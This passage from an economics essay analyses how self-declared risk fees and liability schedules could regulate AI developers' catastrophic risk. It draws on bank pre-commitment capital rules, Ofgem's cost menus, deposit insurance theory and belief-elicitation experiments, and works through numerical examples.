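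Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, reached the much harsher conclusion that the approach works only for banks with unlimited capital, which cannot fail and so don't need it. The banks in Marshall and Venkataraman's model can fail too, but most respond to fines because they have a valuable business to protect.

An AI developer may have an even more valuable business to protect, which gives it a good reason to avoid a catastrophe. But if a catastrophe would destroy the company regardless of the figure it declared, the value of the business gives it no reason to declare its risk honestly.

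### Better fines than the Federal Reserve's

The Board left the exact fines open, but most of the discussion was about charging every bank the same penalty rate. This plan was open to Kobayakawa's objection that a single rate can lead a safer bank to commit more capital than a riskier one. Parkinson reported that by 1998 Kupiec and O'Brien had also concluded that a simple proportional fine would not reliably produce the right commitments.

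*The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital* (Prescott, 1997) treated the proposal as a menu of contracts, each pairing an amount of capital with a schedule of fines. Prescott worked out the best fines for a model in which banks have private information. The proposal's fines were inefficient by comparison and might have had to be very high.

In later work, Marshall and Prescott combined capital requirements with fines that depended on the type of bank. The fines made it much easier to separate high-quality banks from low-quality ones. Low-quality banks paid fines when their returns were high, because the prospect of large profits tempts them to gamble. High-quality banks paid fines on lower returns, which discouraged low-quality banks from choosing the contract meant for high-quality ones.

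With such a menu, the regulator can use good results as well as bad ones, so it doesn't have to wait for a disaster. A catastrophe scheme that records only whether the catastrophe happened lacks that advantage. To gain it, an AI regulator would need to find an outcome that was common enough to observe and closely tied to catastrophic risk.

Kupiec and O'Brien suggested a simpler compromise, in which banks with more capital would face lower penalty rates. A bank that chose to hold a lot of capital would signal that it planned to take little risk, since its shareholders would bear more of any loss. Banks with too little capital would have to follow other rules. A regulator can check a bank's capital much more easily than its intentions, so this rule would require less information than setting a separate fine for each bank.

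### Why regulators never adopted it

The proposal still had support within the Federal Reserve after the trial. In an October 1997 speech, Phillips (1997) praised it as a way to give banks an incentive to be prudent and suspected that regulators could use the same approach in many other areas.

A year later, Parkinson reported that the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, was not actively considering the Pre-Commitment Approach. Most regulators seemed to expect the model-based rules to work well, and some openly doubted that the Pre-Commitment Approach could work at all. The model-based rules were new and already in place, and the main theoretical case for replacing them had weakened when Kupiec and O'Brien acknowledged the limits of a single penalty rate.

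The banks and the regulators had also not agreed on a penalty. Considine called this the most important remaining question. The banks wanted disclosure to be the only penalty, but the Board had wanted a penalty that grew with the excess loss. Disclosure might hurt a bank more if the excess was large, but investors would decide by how much, and regulators could not adjust the amount.

Daripa and Varotto (1998) worried that managers might take risks their shareholders did not want. Their paper, *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, proposed a different penalty. A bank that exceeded its commitment would lose the right to choose its own capital and return to the model-based rules for a set time. Parkinson liked this idea. A bank could commit less than three times its model's estimate, subject to a minimum, but after a breach it would face a multiplier above three for an extended period.

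The compromise would have kept an outside check on the banks while rewarding those that judged their own risks well. It would also have avoided arguments about the size of a fine. But regulators did not adopt this version either, and the penalty again works only if the bank survives. An AI developer that had just caused a catastrophe would hardly care about losing the right to declare its own risk. The penalty would make more sense after smaller incidents, if the regulator also asked developers to declare how likely those were.

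### Ofgem's menu for network companies

Ofgem regulates electricity and gas networks, which are local monopolies, and every few years it decides how much each company may charge its customers. To do this, it needs to know what the company will have to spend, but the company gains if its forecast is too high.

From 2005, Ofgem offered electricity distribution companies a menu of terms for their investment spending. It later called the method the information quality incentive and extended it to gas networks and electricity transmission. Consultants estimated what a company needed to spend. The company then submitted its own forecast, and the ratio between the two figures determined its terms.

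A company whose forecast matched the consultants' estimate received an allowance of 105% of that estimate and a bonus of 2.5%. It kept 40% of any saving against the allowance and bore 40% of any overspending. A company that forecast 40% more than the consultants received a larger allowance, 115% of their estimate, but it kept only 20% of any saving and paid a penalty of 2.4%. A high forecast therefore gave a company a larger allowance and more protection against overspending, but a smaller reward for cutting costs.

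The table shows what a company would gain or lose under the 2005 menu if the consultants' estimate was £100 million.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of savings kept | Result if it spends £100 million | Result if it spends £120 million | Result if it spends £140 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £105 million | 40% | **+£4.5 million** | −£3.5 million | −£11.5 million |
| £120 million | £110 million | 30% | +£3.6 million | **−£2.4 million** | −£8.4 million |
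| £140 million | £115 million | 20% | +£0.6 million | −£3.4 million | **−£7.4 million** |

In each of the last three columns, the company does best when its forecast matches what it spends. The menu is therefore a truthful schedule for costs, much as the quadratic fee is for average harm. Like that fee, it penalises small errors only lightly, because the loss grows with the square of the error. A company that expects to spend £100 million but forecasts £110 million loses only about £250,000.

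The table assumes that the company's forecast doesn't influence the consultants. In practice, a regulator has to base its estimates partly on information from the companies. Suppose a company expects to spend £1 billion, and the consultants would estimate the same. If it forecasts £1.1 billion and they stick to their estimate, it loses about £2.5 million. If its inflated plan persuades them to raise their estimate by just 1%, it ends up about £2 million better off than if it had been honest.

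In the price controls that began in 2013, gas distribution and transmission companies as a group spent well below their allowances. This doesn't prove they inflated their forecasts, because the menu also rewarded them for real savings and some planned work turned out to be unnecessary. Ofgem could see what every company spent but could not easily tell a real saving from a padded forecast.

Critics complained that the menu was complicated and that its rewards for accuracy were small compared with what a company could gain from a higher allowance. Ofgem dropped it from the gas and transmission controls that began in 2021, and from electricity distribution in 2023. Under the replacement, companies keep a larger share of their savings on costs that Ofgem can estimate confidently from independent evidence, and Ofgem can fine them for including poorly justified costs in their plans.

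An AI regulator would need a good independent estimate of catastrophic risk to copy the replacement for Ofgem's menu. The logarithmic price list avoids the menu's weakness because a developer's fee doesn't depend on comparing its declaration with anyone else's estimate. It would have the same weakness if the regulator used each year's declarations to set the next year's fees.

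## Does an honest declaration also lead to the right amount of safety?

A developer could believe that its models have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, declare 5%, pay the fee and do nothing to reduce the risk. The declaration would be honest, but nobody would be safer. A regulator also wants developers to take care, meaning to spend money or give up profit to lower the true probability. These two aims conflict, because honesty is the cheapest choice only if liability falls as the declared risk rises, but developers take the right amount of care only if liability is the same for everyone.

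The calculations below again use invented figures and a developer that cares only about its expected cost.

### What a lower risk is worth to the developer

Under a truthful schedule, a developer with a true probability of p has an expected cost of V(p) = F(p) + pL(p). If it makes its models slightly safer, it becomes less likely to owe L(p). It will also declare slightly less, but this saves it nothing extra, because honesty requires F′(p) + pL′(p) = 0. The lower fee and the higher liability cancel out, which leaves

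V′(p) = L(p).

A developer that removes a little risk therefore gains the amount of risk removed times the liability set by its declaration. On the logarithmic price list with a fee scale of $10 billion, removing a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $7.0 million to a developer whose risk is 0.1%, $4.6 million to one at 1% and $3.0 million to one at 5%.

If a catastrophe would cost society $60 billion, cutting its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $6 million, whichever developer does it. Developers would have the right incentive for care only if L(p) equalled the social harm, H, at every p. But L would then be constant, and the honesty condition means that F would have to be constant too. Every developer would pay the same fee and owe the same damages whatever it declared, so it would have no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

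Suppose one developer has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% risk, and each could cut its risk by 0.05 percentage points for $25 million. Both should, because the reduction is worth $30 million to society. Under the price list, the safer developer would save $36 million and buy the precaution, but the more dangerous one would save only $15 million and turn it down.

The dangerous developer still has a reason to become much safer. Going from 5% to 1% would lower its expected cost by $1.4 billion a year. But society would gain $2.4 billion, so the developer would reject some improvements that would be worth making.

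How much this matters depends on what safety costs. In the table, each developer has to double its safety spending to halve its risk, but some developers start with much more dangerous technology than others. The last column shows how far safety spending plus expected harm exceeds the lowest possible total.

| Best risk for society | Yearly spending needed to reach it | Risk the developer chooses | Liability at that risk | Extra cost to society per year |
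|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $60 million | 0.093% | $69.8 billion | $0.3 million |
| 1% | $600 million | 1.16% | $44.6 billion | $13 million |
| 5% | $3 billion | 7.6% | $25.7 billion | $546 million |

All three developers declare their risk honestly, but nearly all the waste comes from the most dangerous one.

### Keeping the liability close to the harm

If developers can pay, the regulator can easily fix this by adding a constant to every liability, which doesn't affect honesty. Adding $30 billion raises the liability at 5% to $60 billion, which gives the most dangerous developer the right incentive. The other two then spend too much on safety, but this costs society only about $14 million a year in total. When in doubt, the regulator should therefore set the liability too high rather than too low. However, the safest developer must then be able to pay $102 billion.

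The regulator could instead let the liability vary only slightly around $60 billion. With a fee scale of $1 billion and a liability of $60 billion at a declared risk of 1%, a developer would owe $62.3 billion at 0.1% and $58.4 billion at 5%. The most dangerous developer would choose a risk of 5.07%, and the extra cost to society would fall from $546 million to about $0.6 million.

The developer now has less financial reason to declare its risk accurately. Declaring 0.1% when its honest estimate is 1% adds only $14 million to its expected cost, a tenth of what it added under the original list. The fee also falls to $10 million per declared percentage point.

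Every truthful schedule has this trade-off. The expected extra cost of declaring a risk of q when the true risk is a higher p is at most (p − q) × [L(q) − L(p)], where L is the liability tied to each declaration. If the regulator lets the liability differ by at most $6 billion between declarations of 0.1% and 1%, then declaring 0.1% when the true risk is 1% adds an expected cost of at most 0.9% of $6 billion, or $54 million.

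Still, a regulator can give up a good deal of accuracy in the liability without much waste, because the waste grows roughly with the square of the gap between the liability and the social harm. For the middle developer, a flat liability of $50 billion instead of $60 billion would cost society only about $5 million a year. That leaves some room to vary the liability enough to make honesty worthwhile.

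### What it is worth to learn one's own risk

A truthful schedule gives a developer some reason to study its risk, because a better estimate leads to a cheaper declaration. Suppose a developer assumes its risk is 1%, but a study would show that it is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. Under the original price list, the study is worth about $49 million for each year its finding remains valid.

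This gain shrinks with the fee scale. At a scale of $1 billion, the study would be worth only $4.9 million. Under a flat liability, knowing the risk wouldn't help the developer choose a declaration at all.

But a developer might also use the study to decide how careful to be. Suppose the developer could halve its risk for $500 million a year, and faced a flat liability of $60 billion. At a risk of 1%, halving it would cut the developer's expected liability by only $300 million, so it wouldn't do it. At 1.9%, the cut would be $570 million, for a net benefit of $70 million. The study would give the developer an even chance of learning that the precaution is worthwhile, so the study would be worth $35 million to the developer and the same to society.

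Under the original price list, the developer would have more reason to commission the study but less reason to act on it. If it learned that its risk was 1.9%, it would honestly raise its declaration. But halving the risk would then save it only $406 million, so it would still refuse to spend the $500 million. The developer would pay $49 million for a study that would give the regulator a more accurate figure but wouldn't make the models safer unless somebody acted on it.

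### The most that a self-declared fee can charge

So far the developer could pay whatever it owed. Now suppose its collectible assets, A, are $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion. A developer with a 1% annual risk then causes $100 billion in expected harm a year.

A regulator could never collect $10 trillion after a catastrophe, so it might want to charge the whole $100 billion as a fee beforehand. But if the fee depended on the developer's own declaration, the developer could save $100 billion by declaring zero. In return, it would face at most a 1% chance of losing $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion.

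The same limit applies to every schedule. For a developer with a true probability of q to prefer honesty to declaring zero, it must be true that

F(q) + qL(q) ≤ F(0) + qL(0).

The liability can't be less than zero or more than A, so

F(q) − F(0) ≤ qA.

The part of the fee that depends on the declaration therefore can't exceed the declared probability times the collectible assets. For a developer declaring 1%, the ceiling is $5 billion, a twentieth of the expected harm. Bonds or insurance could raise the ceiling by increasing the amount victims can collect.

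The ceiling applies to the risk-based fee and the expected liability combined. A developer can always declare zero risk and face a liability of at most A, so no truthful schedule can make it pay more than qA on average for its risk. A fee based on the developer's own declaration therefore can't make up for uncollectable liability.

A fee at the ceiling would also remove most of a developer's incentive to take care. To charge $5 billion at a 1% risk, the regulator would have to waive all of the developer's liability. Developers could either pay nothing now and risk owing $500 billion later, or pay $5 billion now and owe nothing later. A developer with a 10% risk who chose to pay would owe the same $5 billion as one with a 1% risk, so it would gain nothing from reducing its risk slightly.

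A smoother schedule raises less money. Suppose the liability falls in a straight line from $500 billion at a declaration of zero to nothing at 2%, and the fee rises along the curve that makes an honest declaration cheapest for the developer. A developer that declares 1% then pays a fee of $1.25 billion and faces a liability of $250 billion if a catastrophe occurs. Cutting its risk by 0.1 percentage points would save it roughly $250 million, while society would gain $10 billion.

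The regulator could charge every developer an additional flat fee of any size without tempting them to lie. But a flat fee doesn't reward care, and a large one could drive out safe developers along with dangerous ones. The regulator could charge for the rest of the expected harm according to risk, but it would need a risk estimate that developers couldn't lower just by declaring a lower risk.

Such a large gap between private and social gains is also a reason to subsidise safety research. Developers benefit from one another's research, so each would prefer someone else to pay for it. Trout would spend the fees from the proposed government indemnity programme on matching developers' contributions, using a formula called quadratic financing. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive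 $16 million, with the fund supplying $12 million. A single developer giving $4 million would get no match. Trout acknowledges that the fund would need protection against collusion and against one contributor posing as several.

### The dispute over deposit insurance

Economists have debated a similar conflict in deposit insurance. In *Risk-based Deposit Insurance*, Pecchenino criticised the American insurer for not adjusting its premiums for risk. A fair premium would equal the insurer's expected cost, so riskier banks would pay more. But banks know more about their own risk than the insurer does.

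Suppose a bank earns $2 on every $100 of deposits before paying for insurance, and can attract $100 million of deposits. Insuring each $100 costs the insurer an average of 50 cents at a safe bank and $1 at a risky one. If the insurer charged each bank the average cost for the type it declared, the risky bank would call itself safe and save $500,000.

The insurer could prevent this by capping deposits at about $67 million for any bank that claims to be safe. The risky bank would then earn $1 million whether it lied or not. The cap works like a capital requirement, since a bank with fewer deposits has to raise more of its money from shareholders.

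Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) argued in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* that no such arrangement can work in a competitive, deregulated banking industry without a subsidy linked to deposits. In their model, banks report their capital and the insurer sets premiums accordingly, but the result also holds for other ways of sorting banks. One reason, in terms of the example, is that if competition left an honest risky bank with no profit on its deposits, it would lose nothing by calling itself safe. It would earn 50 cents on every $100 of deposits it took under the safe bank's terms, so no deposit limit above zero would deter it.

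Chan and colleagues allow one exception, when the insurer is less averse to risk than anyone else in the economy. Such an insurer could presumably cover its costs while charging less than private investors would to bear the same risk, which would leave the banks some profit.

Freixas and Rochet (1995, published in a journal in 1998), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, replied that fair premiums become possible once banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits. In the example, the $2 provides that reason by making the right to take more deposits worth paying for. But they found that fair premiums are never desirable. In the example, the insurer keeps the risky bank honest by making the safe bank turn away $33 million of deposits, which costs the safe bank $500,000 a year. If the insurer charged the risky bank 75 cents instead of $1, it could raise the safe bank's deposit limit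 to $83 million and halve that cost, but it would lose $250,000 on the risky bank. Freixas and Rochet calculated the schedule that best balances the cost of banks' private information against the cost of "unfair competition".

The two papers therefore disagree mostly about whether deposits earn banks anything they would not want to lose. Neither paper found a way to get honest reports and charge every bank exactly for its risk without giving something up, and this shared result matters more for AI.

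Later schemes also put the least pressure on the riskiest banks. In *Optimal Regulation of a Fully Insured Deposit Banking System* (Freixas and Gabillon, 1996), the best policy subsidises the industry when the regulator can't observe the quality of banks' loans. Low-quality banks pay high premiums but face no capital requirement, while high-quality banks accept a capital requirement in return for lower premiums. The model doesn't cover how much care banks take, since they can't change how volatile their loans are. *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance under Adverse Selection* (Niinimäki, 2003) achieves fair premiums by fully insuring high-risk banks and only partly insuring low-risk ones. An AI developer that declares a high risk likewise pays more in advance and has less at stake afterwards.

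A bank can also describe itself honestly and then take on more risk. In *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1998) set fair premiums for four hypothetical banks, based on the investments that were best for each. Two of the banks would have gained by switching to riskier assets once the insurer had set the premium. A developer on the price list has less reason to do this, because it still faces the liability after paying the fee. If a developer declared 1% and then let its risk rise to 2%, its expected liability would grow by $461 million.

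Kupiec and O'Brien also found a case in which fair insurance needs no subsidy, even in a competitive industry. If banks can raise money from shareholders without extra cost, each can back all its insured deposits with risk-free bonds. The insurer then bears no risk and can charge nothing. This works because the insurer can never lose more than the deposits, and the bank already holds that money. To remove the insurer's risk in the same way, an AI developer would have to set aside $10 trillion.

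Nagarajan and Sealey (1998), in *State-Contingent Regulatory Mechanisms and Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance*, were more hopeful. They designed rules that solve either the honesty problem or the care problem without a subsidy, and set out conditions for addressing both at once. Under these rules, banks are charged afterwards based on how they performed relative to the market. Like Marshall and Prescott's fines, the rules would suit AI only if the regulator found a frequent outcome that was closely tied to catastrophic risk.

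### Developers that are honestly too optimistic

A developer that underestimates its risk will also undervalue safety, even if its declaration is honest and its liability is set correctly. Suppose it believes its risk is 0.1% when the true figure is 5%. A catastrophe would cause $60 billion in social harm, and the developer would be liable for that amount whatever risk it declared. It could halve the risk for $200 million. By its own estimate, this would reduce its expected liability by only $30 million, so it would refuse, although the real expected benefit is $1.5 billion.

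*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is mainly about this disagreement. In its model, a developer first decides how many people may use a new AI system. A limited release may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer can then release it to everyone or withdraw it. Developers are generally more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

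Guerreiro and colleagues first consider a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, which works like full liability. This tax leads to the best possible decisions about testing and release if the developer and society hold the same beliefs. A developer that is too optimistic underestimates the tax it will owe and releases too much. A developer that was certain its system was harmless would ignore the tax.

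The paper then considers a tax that the developer pays in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm to the public. This removes most of the problem, but the tax still needs adjusting for what the developer believes. A developer may suffer some of the harm itself, and an optimistic one underestimates that part. An optimistic developer also expects a trial to go well, so it wants to include too many people. It should therefore pay more than a pessimistic one.

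If the regulator relied on developers to state their own beliefs, developers would exaggerate their pessimism to pay less tax. Suppose the regulator expects a developer to suffer $10 million of harm itself, but the developer expects only $2 million. The tax would include a surcharge for the $8 million difference, which the developer could avoid by claiming to agree with the regulator. In a self-declared risk scheme, the fee instead tempts developers to understate the risk.

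Guerreiro and colleagues compare direct regulation with taxes proportional to the number of users. None of these taxes ties a later penalty to the developer's declared beliefs, so the paper's result doesn't show that a truthful schedule would fail to reveal what the developer believes. But such a schedule would only reveal beliefs, so an honest optimist would still release too much unless the regulator charged it more or stepped in.

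Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator control releases directly. It would first allow a full release or limit the system to a trial of a set size. After seeing the results, it would approve the system for everyone or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to release at least as widely as the regulator allows. The policy also still works under limited liability, which they model by capping each period's taxes at the developer's sales revenue. With that cap, a tax on actual harm fails even when everyone agrees about the risk.

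In the 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues had instead found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough. When testing was cheap, they favoured combining compulsory tests with liability, which came close to the best outcome even when developers could not pay for all the harm. Their advice evidently depends a good deal on how they set up the model.

The newer version uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, so it treats a developer's optimism as a problem even when that optimism is correct. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce the payments. A self-declared risk scheme depends on similar conditions. Declarations are valuable if the main difficulty is that developers know things the regulator doesn't. But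 if both sides have much the same evidence and interpret it differently, the regulator mostly learns from a declaration that the developer disagrees.

The model's trials are poorly suited to catastrophic risks. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. But a single user could start an AI-assisted epidemic, and an AI system could cause a disaster inside the company before any release. A trial in which nothing went wrong would also provide little evidence about a one-in-a-thousand danger. If a release can't be undone, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator approve it only if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. The regulator would have to estimate both before anyone had used the system.

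## How does risk aversion change what is declared?

A developer that cares only about its average bill treats a 1% chance of owing $46.1 billion as no worse than a certain bill of $461 million. Most owners would prefer the certain bill, and many would pay somewhat more to avoid the risk of the debt. This preference, which economists call risk aversion, gives a developer a reason to declare more risk than it believes it poses, because a higher declaration raises the fee but reduces the possible debt.

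### A dollar after the disaster

A risk-averse developer values an extra dollar more when it has less money. Let W0 be its wealth after paying the fee if no catastrophe happens, and W1 its wealth after paying both the fee and the liability if one does. Let u′(W0) and u′(W1) be the value it places on one more dollar in each case.

Under a truthful schedule, removing a dollar of liability costs q dollars in fees at a declaration of q. The developer pays the fee whatever happens, so each dollar of it costs the average of the two values, (1 − p)u′(W0) + pu′(W1). The relief from liability helps only after a catastrophe, so it is worth pu′(W1). The developer raises its declaration until the cost equals the benefit, which happens at

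q = pu′(W1) ÷ [(1 − p)u′(W0) + pu′(W1)].

If a dollar were worth the same to the developer with or without a catastrophe, this would reduce to q = p. But the liability makes the developer poorer after a catastrophe, so a dollar is worth more to it then (u′(W1) is the larger marginal utility), and it declares a risk above p.

Suppose the developer has logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which halving its wealth doubles the value of an extra dollar. Suppose also that it has $100 billion, believes its risk is 1% and faces the original price list, with a fee scale of $10 billion and no constant added to the liability. It would declare about 1.7%, making its fee $168 million and its liability $40.9 billion, so a catastrophe would leave it with $59 billion. Declaring 1% would cost it $16 million less on average, but its liability in a catastrophe would be $5.2 billion higher.

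| True probability | Declared with wealth of $100 billion | Declared with wealth of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.05% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 5.1% |

The safest developers overstate their risk by the largest proportion, because low declarations carry the largest liabilities. The developer with $100 billion would never declare a risk below about 0.0045%, however safe it thought it was, because the liability at that figure would take everything it had.

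Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove similar results for all proper scoring rules on yes-or-no events. Under the usual rules, a risk-averse forecaster moves every report towards 50%, and a more risk-averse one moves it further. But if one outcome always leaves the forecaster poorer, they overstate the chance of that outcome, however likely they believe it to be. An AI developer is in this position because a catastrophe always costs it money.

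### A declaration as insurance

A catastrophe would probably cost a developer more than its liability, because customers might leave and governments might withdraw licences. If the developer with $100 billion also expected to lose $40 billion of business in a catastrophe, it would declare a risk of about 3.7%. This declaration would in effect buy insurance from the regulator. It would cost the developer $136 million a year more on average than an honest one, but would cut its liability by $13 billion if a catastrophe happened, when it would most need the money.

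For the same reason, a risk-averse developer declares a higher probability when the constant in the liability schedule, L0, is larger, while a developer that cares only about its average bill ignores L0. Under the schedule that held liability near $60 billion with a fee scale of $1 billion, the developer with $100 billion and a true probability of 1% would declare 2.4%. The schedule that gives better incentives for safety therefore makes the declaration less accurate.

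A developer might also buy real insurance. If it can buy as much cover as it likes, it will use whichever is cheaper, the insurer or the regulator, until their prices are equal. If cover costs 1.2 cents per dollar of liability insured, the developer that would otherwise have declared 1.7% insures about $27 billion of its liability and declares 1.2%. If cover costs only 0.8 cents, it insures the whole liability and declares 0.8%, although it still believes the risk is 1%. It buys no insurance only if cover costs more than about 1.7 cents.

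An insured developer therefore declares the probability implied by the insurer's price instead of its own belief. Armantier and Treich derive the same effect for forecasters who can bet on the event they are predicting. Over a range of beliefs, a forecaster's best report depends only on the odds of the bet. If a regulator made insurance compulsory, the declaration might tell it only what it could learn by asking the insurer for a quote.

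### When the losses have a limit

The distortion reverses when the developer can't pay its full liability. It then behaves as if it liked risk, declaring less risk to save on the fee and accepting a larger possible debt, because other people will bear part of that debt.

Suppose a company has $50 billion and a true catastrophe probability of 1%, and its decision-makers care only about the average bill. An honest declaration costs them $561 million. Declaring almost zero means a 1% chance of losing the whole company, an average cost of $500 million, so they declare as little as the rules allow. On this price list, any company with less than about $56 billion to lose would do the same.

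Now suppose a founder with logarithmic utility and no other wealth runs the company. Logarithmic utility treats total ruin as infinitely bad, so the founder would never make a declaration that risked it. The founder declares 3.2%, pays $319 million and would keep about $15 billion after a catastrophe. Two companies with the same assets and the same risk can therefore make declarations at opposite ends of the scale, depending on who decides.

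### Shareholders, founders and managers

A shareholder with 1% of their savings in the developer would hardly notice the liability, so they would want a declaration very close to the true probability. Diversification would not protect them from a disaster large enough to hurt other companies too. If such a disaster would take a fifth of their other savings, a shareholder with logarithmic utility would prefer to declare about 1.25% when the true probability is 1%.

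Founders often have most of their wealth in one company. A founder who owns 5% of the $100 billion developer and nothing else would declare the same 1.7% as the company in the first example, because logarithmic utility depends only on the proportion of wealth lost. If half of the founder's wealth were elsewhere, the founder would declare about 1.3%.

Managers usually pay neither the fee nor the liability, but they can lose their jobs or much of their pay if their company fails. *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Regulation of Bank Capital* (Daripa and Varotto, 2006) cites research on American companies that filed for bankruptcy, which found that half of the managers lost their jobs and those who stayed received on average 35% of their previous pay. Managers also worry about their reputations and lawsuits. Generous severance terms and pensions that survive a failure reduce these fears.

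Such fears give managers a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but no direct reason to declare a high figure. A manager who expects to be dismissed after any catastrophe gains nothing personally from having reduced the company's liability. A bonus tied to annual profit would favour a low declaration, because the fee reduces profit every year, but fear of being blamed for declaring too little would favour a high one.

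Owners can correct some of this through pay. In their 1998 work on bank capital, Daripa and Varotto find that owners can write suitable contracts for managers who care only about money. But some managers also want to become stars by making spectacular profits. Tight control would reduce the owners' profit, so they choose looser controls and accept some chance of very large losses. An AI executive who wants to be first to release a new kind of model poses a similar problem.

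### Advance rules and later penalties

In Daripa and Varotto's 2006 model, a regulator can see how much capital a bank has and what share of its money is in risky assets, but not how risky its assets are or how cautious its manager is. The regulator can limit the share in risky assets in advance, or let the manager choose it and impose penalties after large losses.

A limit set in advance doesn't use what the bank knows about its assets. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator wants a bank's value to vary by 6% a year. The bank can buy a risky asset whose value varies by either 10% or 20%. If the regulator assumes 15%, it lets the bank put 40% of its money in the asset. The bank's value then varies by 4% if the asset is the safer kind and by 8% if it is the riskier kind. The manager knows which kind it is, but the limit is the same either way. However, the limit restrains every bold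 manager equally, so the regulator doesn't need to know how bold each one is.

Later penalties, by contrast, make full use of the bank's knowledge, because a manager who faces them buys less of the asset when it is riskier. But a bold manager still takes more risk than a timid one, and the regulator can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the boldest unregulated manager takes nearly twice as much risk as the most timid. Stricter penalties narrow this gap because they affect bold managers more.

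Daripa and Varotto conclude that combining an advance limit with penalties works better than using either alone. The best combination always includes some advance limit. A regulator that cares mainly about safety can combine strong penalties with a loose limit if the bank has plenty of capital and penalties restrain bold managers more than timid ones. A bank with little capital needs a strict limit, because some of its managers would ignore any penalty the regulator could collect. If a bank knows no more about its risk than the regulator does, the regulator should rely on the advance limit alone.

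A self-declared risk scheme relies on later penalties, so what a declaration reveals depends on the developer's risk aversion, which the regulator doesn't know. A declaration of 1.7% could come from a cautious developer that believes the risk is 1%, or from one that believes it is 1.7% and cares only about its average bill. The model also suggests that regulators should rely mainly on fixed safety rules for AI catastrophes, because a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe resembles the bank with little capital, and one that cannot measure its own risk resembles the bank without private information. The declaration would be most useful for smaller disasters and for risks the developer understands much better than the regulator does.

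### Experiments with dice and urns

Researchers have tested how people respond to scoring rules by asking about events whose probabilities the researchers know. Armantier and Treich ran such an experiment with 301 people in Burkina Faso in 2009. Participants chose payments under a quadratic scoring rule for 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%.

On average, people overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, as the theory of risk aversion predicts. The distortion was significantly larger when the payments were multiplied by ten, which made the top payment slightly more than a new graduate earned in a month. When the payments were imaginary, the answers were less biased but more erratic. People who were promised a bonus if an event happened reported a lower chance of it, and those who bet more on an event distorted their reports of it more.

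People also distorted their answers more when the probabilities were hard to work out. Armantier and Treich show that a dislike of uncertain probabilities would add to the effect of risk aversion. The chance of an AI catastrophe is much harder to work out than the odds of a dice roll, so a developer's declaration might rise further.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, tried to correct the distortion after the fact. They first asked each person about events with known probabilities. If someone regularly reported 30% when the true probability was 20%, the researchers could then read that person's reports of 30% as 20% on questions with no known probability, such as their example of whether it snowed in Amsterdam in March 1861. *Lossed in translation* reports that the 93 participants who judged known probabilities gave exactly 50% as their answer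 more than three times as often as they should have, which ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) instead changes the payment so that a report affects only the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the quadratic version, someone who reports a probability q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The only possible results are winning and losing, so even a very cautious person should want the highest overall chance of winning, which an honest report provides.

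Hossain and Okui tested the method on 153 students in Japan, who reported the chance of drawing a ball of a certain colour from an urn of 100 balls. Each student used both methods, one paying in lottery chances and the other in money, and the payments were real. The average squared error was 106 with lottery chances and 170 with money, or typical errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points. More cautious students moved their reports towards 50% when paid in money, but caution made no measurable difference with lottery chances. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that the result held when different people used each method.

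### Why the lottery misfired

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people were honest because of the lottery's incentives or in spite of them. They told participants the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. They showed one group exactly how each report affected the chance of winning the $8 prize, and told another group only that honesty gave the best chance of winning it.

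The group that saw the numbers reported a false figure 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the group that didn't see them. For chances other than 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The false reports in the first group tended towards 50%. In another version, participants gradually discovered how the payments worked, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

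The incentives explain much of this. If the true chance of red is 80%, someone who reports 80% wins 96% of the time when the urn is red but only 36% of the time when it is blue. Reporting 70% changes those figures to 91% and 51%. That looks better to someone who compares the five points lost with the fifteen gained and forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. The penalty for this mistake is also small, because the overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%.

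Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. A calculator that combined the two chances into one reduced false reports to 32.5% and removed the bias towards 50%, which suggests that confusion caused much of the misreporting. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), concludes that the most popular methods of asking for beliefs discourage honest answers.

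### Remedies for a company that could owe billions

A developer would probably avoid the confusion that Danz and colleagues found, because its accountants would calculate the expected cost of each declaration, as the calculator did for the students. But a regulator could not copy the version that worked best, in which participants never saw the payments. It would have to publish the fees and liabilities in advance, and the developer's lawyers would study them.

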